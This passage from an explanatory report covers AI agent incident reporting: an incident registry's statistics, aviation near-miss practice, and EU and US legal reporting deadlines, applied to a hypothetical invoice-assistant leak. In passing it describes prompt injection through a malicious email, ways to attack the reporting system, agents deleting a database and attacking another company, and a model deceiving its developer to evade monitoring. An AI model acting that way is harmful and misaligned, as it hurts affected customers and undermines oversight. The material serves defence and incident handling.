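A full trace of the incident would contain customers' data, the company's instructions to the assistant and the layout of its systems. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose. They suggest different levels of detail for public reports, attempts to reproduce an incident and court cases.

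Attackers could also exploit the reporting system:

- An attacker who knows what a report must contain could attack a company in order to force its confidential information into one.
- An attacker who knows the reporting form could design an attack that it doesn't capture.
- Someone could hide secret data inside a long report, where a reader is unlikely to notice it.
- If an agent writes or analyzes reports, an attacker could hijack that agent too.

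Publishing only totals doesn't remove the risk. Suppose the operator of a log announces that five logistics companies lost an average of 100 records each. A competitor that had submitted four of those reports, claiming a loss of ten records in each, could work out that the fifth company lost 460. Checking who submits reports makes this harder, which is an argument for a membership scheme like MITRE's.

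For standardized reports, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories over free text, with enough reports in each category that none identifies a company. This conflicts with their advice to describe the whole sequence of actions, since a detailed sequence may be unique enough to identify the company. A short list of standard actions would be a reasonable compromise. For example, "read outside content, looked up private data, sent web request" fits many companies but still shows the order of actions that caused the leak.

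### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

The Agent Incident Registry, from September 2026, collects public accounts of what agents have done and what researchers have shown agents could do. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including CVE advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging 115 duplicates. Each record has a link and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a source.

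The registry separates events that harmed a real person or organization from demonstrations that harm was possible. It also records how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 1% |
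| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% is the share of registry entries that involve harm, not the rate at which agents cause harm. Calculating that rate would require the total number of times people used agents, which the registry doesn't have. The share also depends on what people publish. If researchers disclosed another 200 vulnerabilities that had hurt nobody, it would fall from 38% to 27%, although no agent had become safer. The figure of 2 in 199 is roughly what coordinated disclosure should produce, because finders try to report a vulnerability before anyone exploits it.

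A few publishers strongly influence the results. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involved realized harm. That share rises to 31% without the records from one independent research site, and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

Requiring approval may well prevent harm, but because of the same problem, we can't tell from these records how much. In those 336 records, realized harm appears in 8% of cases involving systems that needed approval and 54% of cases involving fully autonomous ones. But the approval group contains only two records of attacks in the wild or safety failures, while the autonomous group contains 33. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, they got 41% and 45%, so most of the difference disappeared. They warn that some of the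 groups are too small for this adjustment to be precise.

One curator assigned or settled all the original labels. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure whether two people working independently would have classified the events the same way. The researchers mark the agent's role as debatable in 113 records. Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how serious the problem looks. They disclose this conflict and plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't operating when they froze the data for the paper.

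### Near misses and lessons from aviation

Aviation has long collected reports of events that nearly became accidents. NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System combines several reports of one event into a single incident. Kumar and colleagues cite the program's warning that its reports can't show how often such events happen or establish a stable trend. Because people choose whether to report, a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

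People who fear punishment have an obvious reason not to report an incident. A 2014 EU aviation regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with rules for removing identities from reports and treating reporters without blame. Pustozerova and colleagues use this example to argue that reporting can be required while the people who report are protected. If an AI incident involved an assistant connected to a customer database, the protection would have to cover the engineer who connected it, because that person probably knows the most about what went wrong.

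The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, which it defines as cases where something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor count it as a near miss if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. They usually exclude cases where a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down, because its safeguard worked.

This rule keeps a public archive from filling up with routine blocked attacks. A company's internal log should be broader. If the harness had blocked the stranger's web request, the company would still want to know that somebody had tried, which safeguard stopped the attempt and whether the next one might get through. Public sources rarely include this information. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, they don't establish how the safeguards performed.

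Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies. A company with ten times as many users as another could have twice as many incidents and still be safer per user. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating counts as safety rates without a measure of use and an account of what the database misses. They expect the database to overrepresent English-language reporting, wealthy countries and prominent companies. A company's count can also change when editors merge two names for it. The OECD's data have a similar limit, and *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyzes them as shares of media coverage.

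### Whether logs prevent repeated failures

The AI Incident Database exists partly to make similar incidents less likely to recur, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The number of incidents in the database can't show whether it does this, because the total would grow with the use of AI and with press attention even if every record prevented several failures. Kumar and colleagues have the same goal for their registry, but rule out using it to estimate failure rates or the effect of safeguards.

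There is better evidence that a log can improve testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, so none covers a failure without an attacker, like the Replit deletion. The registry contains 92 such failures, 87 of which caused real harm. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would miss this category. However, the comparison covers only one set of tests and doesn't show that anyone has since closed the gap.

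Some of the cases described earlier suggest that recording incidents is not enough. Flowise's validator failed again after its maintainers had patched earlier ways to bypass it. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that another team had already seen the agents' message board. A shared log might have helped them, but only if someone had searched it during the outage.

A more convincing test would measure what readers do with a record. Researchers could send an incident record to half of a group of companies with similar products, then check a few months later how many in each half had fixed the same fault. They could also track what the AI Incident Database calls variants, which are new incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A fall in variants after publication would be encouraging, though the vendor's patch might have caused it. Confidential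 sharing is harder for outsiders to judge because they can't see which records members received.

The company in the invoice case can use its own record without waiting for such studies. It can turn the sequence into an automated test that runs before every update, and give someone a week to check whether any of its other assistants can read outside text, look up private data and send a web request.

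## Meeting legal reporting duties and deadlines

The company in the invoice case can choose whether to share its incident record with a voluntary log. It has less choice about telling the authorities. One leak can start several legal deadlines, because cybersecurity law is concerned with the weakness in the product, data protection law with the people whose records leaked, and AI law mostly with much graver harm. The main duties looked like this in autumn 2026:

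| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or workaround |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | Manufacturer | Severe incident affecting the product's security | The same | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month after the second notice |
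| GDPR, Article 33 | Organization that controls the data | Personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The same | Breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 2, 10 or 15 days |
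| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developer of frontier models | Critical safety incident | State office for AI oversight | 72 hours |
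| US CIRCIA, not yet in force | Critical infrastructure company | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom |

### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) governs the security of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026, including to products already on sale. Most of its other duties start on December 11, 2027.

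Article 14 of the act (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) requires up to three reports about an exploited vulnerability. The early warning, due within 24 hours, has to include little more than a list of the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. The notification due within 72 hours describes the product, the vulnerability and the exploit in general terms, and lists any steps users can take to protect themselves. The final report adds the vulnerability's severity, the details of the fix and whatever the manufacturer knows about the attacker.

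A good-faith finder's successful test doesn't count as exploitation. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the EU's trigger for reporting with the American idea of a "known exploited vulnerability". CISA publishes a list of these vulnerabilities, with deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. In the EU, the manufacturer instead reports to the authorities in confidence.

A severe incident is a separate category. The act's preamble gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. The invoice leak fits the first category better, because the stranger exploited the finished product and didn't interfere with how the firm builds it.

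Manufacturers file through one online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. That team forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a report sent to the wrong national team may be invalid, and the manufacturer would have to file again. Registration takes a few minutes for someone who already has an EU login with two-step sign-in, so it makes sense to create that login before an emergency.

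The manufacturer also has to tell affected users about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves. The act sets no fixed deadline for this, but if the manufacturer is slow, the national team may tell users itself. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later ones.

The hardest question in practice is when the reporting period starts. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, points out that a customer complaint or a media report can start it, just as an internal alert can. The European Commission's guidance allows time for an initial assessment and treats the manufacturer as aware once that assessment gives a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the new reporting platform doesn't record when a manufacturer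 became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The manufacturer therefore needs its own record of when the complaint arrived, who assessed it and when they reached a conclusion.

This assessment is easier to get wrong for an AI product, because an attack that fails on the engineer's first try may work on the next. A trace of the real leak is reliable evidence on its own, so a firm that waited to reproduce the leak before starting the reporting clock would have trouble defending the delay.

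### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets deadlines for the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. In the invoice case, the controller is the company running the assistant. It must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. If it takes longer, it must explain the delay. It can send information in stages, so an incomplete investigation doesn't justify a delay. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those too minor to report.

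A processor, which handles personal data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay. A model developer that receives a company's prompts is often a processor.

The GDPR covers accidental loss and destruction of personal data as well as theft. An agent that deleted a company's live database of 340 customers could therefore cause a reportable breach even though nobody attacked it. Whether the company must also notify the customers depends on whether the risk to them is high. That is much more likely if the database held bank details and home addresses than if it held only business phone numbers.

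In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. The 72-hour deadline applies unless legislators adopt that change. Deployers such as hospitals and electricity suppliers may also have to send a separate warning within 24 hours under NIS2, the EU's law on the security of essential services. Banks have separate deadlines under DORA, the law on the financial sector's digital resilience.

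### The AI Act after the Omnibus

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident. The act defines this as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

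A provider generally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for an incident involving critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule is another reason to copy the evidence before repairing anything.

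Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements. If those rules are postponed too, as they appear to be, no provider clearly has a duty to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Article 73 could instead be read as applying from its own start date in August to systems that are already recognizably high-risk, such as hiring systems. That reading would give the August date some effect, but it would also attach a duty to a legal category that doesn't yet apply. The logging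 rules are in the same chapter, so a provider that reported now might lack the records that later reports will rely on.

Article 55 is less affected because it covers general-purpose models with systemic risk instead of high-risk systems. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models.

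The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, turns "without undue delay" into dates in its Commitment 9:

| Type of incident | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

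Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day category makes the Code more useful for security than Article 73 alone, which has no deadline specific to cyberattacks. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would seem to fall within that category, if the Code covers the model involved.

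The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that if one company provides both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, reports of serious incidents in that system go to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

### American state and federal law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

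- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

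New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar but allows 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Under amendments made in 2026, the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face shows how high these thresholds are. It caused no deaths or injuries, and only the fourth category seems to apply. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether the agents' conduct showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

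The United States has no general federal duty to report cyber incidents. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its main duties don't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. The agency sent that rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and it was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The new form CISA released that week doesn't create any duties. Federal civilian agencies already have to report incidents, and CISA encourages everyone else to do so.

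CISA estimates that the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It would exempt many small businesses, but not all. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, though the final terms and date aren't public.

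Narrower federal duties already apply. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists a 72-hour reporting rule for cleared defense contractors and a rule that listed companies must disclose an incident within four business days of determining that it is material. Every state also has a law on personal-data breaches, so a leak of American customers' records can require notices even when no AI law applies.

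### Where no clock starts

Nobody had a duty to tell an authority when the finder reported the leak, because it had been tested with invented customers and not exploited. The CRA requires a vulnerability to be reported only if a malicious actor has exploited it, and the GDPR requires a report only if real personal data has been breached. EchoLeak, which has no known victim, wouldn't have required a report either. Article 15 of the CRA lets anyone report a vulnerability or near miss voluntarily, but ENISA's platform doesn't accept such reports yet.

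The CRA covers a product's remote data processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer either designed it or is responsible for its design. A server that the small firm built to support an installed assistant would probably qualify. A model that another company built and hosts for many customers probably wouldn't be part of the firm's product. A service used only through a browser may fall outside the act. If it does, a serious vulnerability could lead each deployer to file a GDPR notice while the company that can fix it files no report.

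The CRA has lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", but the framework's two volunteer maintainers don't qualify because they have no organization. A steward has to be a legal person that provides sustained support for software intended for commercial activities, as Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* sets out. The volunteers could become manufacturers if they began to sell the framework. Foundations that do qualify as stewards have until December 11, 2027 to comply. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) could mislead them, because it describes stewards' duties next to the September 2026 date without giving the later one. Linux Foundation's *Notify about Vulnerabilities and Incidents* advises such projects to notify users as well, which for most means a public notice.

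The leak is too small for an AI law, because an assistant that summarizes invoices isn't in one of the AI Act's high-risk categories and 340 customer records are nowhere near a catastrophe. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so somebody might argue that the leak is a serious incident under the Act, but the GDPR is the more natural route. A GDPR report tells the authorities how many people were affected and the likely consequences, but it isn't specifically required to include the sequence of tool calls, which an AI regulator would want to study.

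**An agent with no attacker behind it.** If an agent breaks into another company's system while pursuing its own task, it is unclear who the "malicious actor" would be. None of the AI laws above plainly requires the developer to warn the victim. The reports they require go to government offices, so an organization in the position of Australia's Medicare could still wait weeks to hear from the developer.

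### The invoice incident from hour 0

Suppose the company and the small firm are in the same EU country, and the firm sells the assistant as software that customers install. The incident begins with the monitoring alert, as before.

| Hours after the alert | The company (deployer) | The small firm (application vendor) | Framework's maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | Phones the firm | Notes the time of the call and starts its assessment | |
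| 3 | Confirms that 340 customers' records left. **The GDPR's 72 hours start.** | Receives the trace | |
| 6 | | Confirms that the stranger exploited its harness. **The CRA's 24 and 72 hours start.** | |
| 14 | Installs the new harness setting | Supplies the setting and warns its other customers | |
| 24 | Writes to the 340 customers | | |
| 30 | | **Early warning due** | |
| 75 | **Notice to the data protection authority due** | | |
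| 78 | | **Fuller notification due** | |
| 120 | | Traces the fault to the sample application and tells the maintainers | Start work on the sample, with no legal deadline |
| 350 | | **Final report due** | May still be preparing their fix |

Both companies would be wise to aim to report before their deadlines. An authority might decide that the company became aware at the first alert, which would move its deadline from hour 75 to hour 72. The reporting periods also run through weekends, so if an alert came on a Friday evening, the firm's early warning would be due in the early hours of Sunday.

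The final report is due 14 days after hour 14, because the act refers to a "corrective or mitigating measure" and the harness setting is at least a mitigation. The 14 days arguably start at hour 6, when customers can already switch off web requests. ENISA's factsheet mentions only a corrective measure, such as a patch, so a firm relying on it might wait for the lasting repair. But the act takes precedence over the factsheet, so the firm may have to file its final report before that repair is finished.

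At hour 120, the other vendors that copied the sample become involved. A vendor that removed the web-request tool has nothing to report, because nobody can exploit the fault in its product. It is less clear whether an attack on the small firm's customers makes the same fault "actively exploited" in the remaining vendors' products. If it does, a coordinator that tells ten vendors on the same morning may start ten 24-hour reporting periods, which a voluntary embargo doesn't stop.

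The table does not list the model's developer. The developer may have to help the company with its GDPR notice, but the leak falls well short of the state laws' thresholds and does not fit Article 55 well.

### Telling authorities before a patch exists

The 24-hour rule was controversial long before it applied. In October 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter opposing an early draft of the rule. They argued that governments might use the reports for surveillance or attacks, that a store of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract hackers, and that forced early reporting could disrupt coordinated disclosure. They wanted manufacturers to report within 72 hours of a fix becoming public, and a ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes.

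Theft of the collected reports remains a concern. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* describes them as a continuously updated registry of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses in products across Europe. Katie Moussouris raised the same objection to the American clearinghouse, and in Europe companies are required to contribute.

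The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If a product is available in all 27 EU countries, 27 national teams and ENISA may receive the notice. Using the embargo example's invented 1% risk per recipient, the chance of a leak is about 25%, compared with 2% for a product available in only one country.

On the other hand, at least one attacker is already using these vulnerabilities, which weakens the usual case for waiting for a patch. A national team may know of other victims, or could warn hospitals before the manufacturer has found all those affected. An early warning also lets users take precautions, such as switching off the invoice assistant's web requests.

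The act also limits what a leak would reveal. In the first two reports, the manufacturer describes the "general nature" of an exploit and does not have to include a working copy. The receiving team can delay forwarding a notice for justified security reasons, including when coordinated disclosure is under way. In particularly exceptional cases, such as an imminent high risk from spreading the information, even ENISA gets only an outline at first. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page notes that a further regulation, adopted in December 2025, sets the terms for delays. These rules do not allow the manufacturer to delay its own report to the national team.

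These safeguards address the objection about theft better than the one about governments. Articles 14 to 17 require secure handling and, when no fix exists, sharing only with those who need to know, but they don't ban states from using reports for their own intelligence work. Adding such a ban would not hinder defenders. Early notice of exploited vulnerabilities is still worth the risk overall, provided that the notices stay general and somebody uses them to warn users. Extending the duty to unexploited vulnerabilities would be much harder to justify, because the authorities' copy of a report might then be the first one an attacker could steal.

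There is little evidence yet on either side. The platform opened in September 2026, and ENISA's first report on the trends it reveals isn't due until September 2028. Until then, the small firm can write in its 72-hour notification that a malicious email can make the assistant send customer records to an outside address. It can leave out the email's text and mark the information as highly sensitive.
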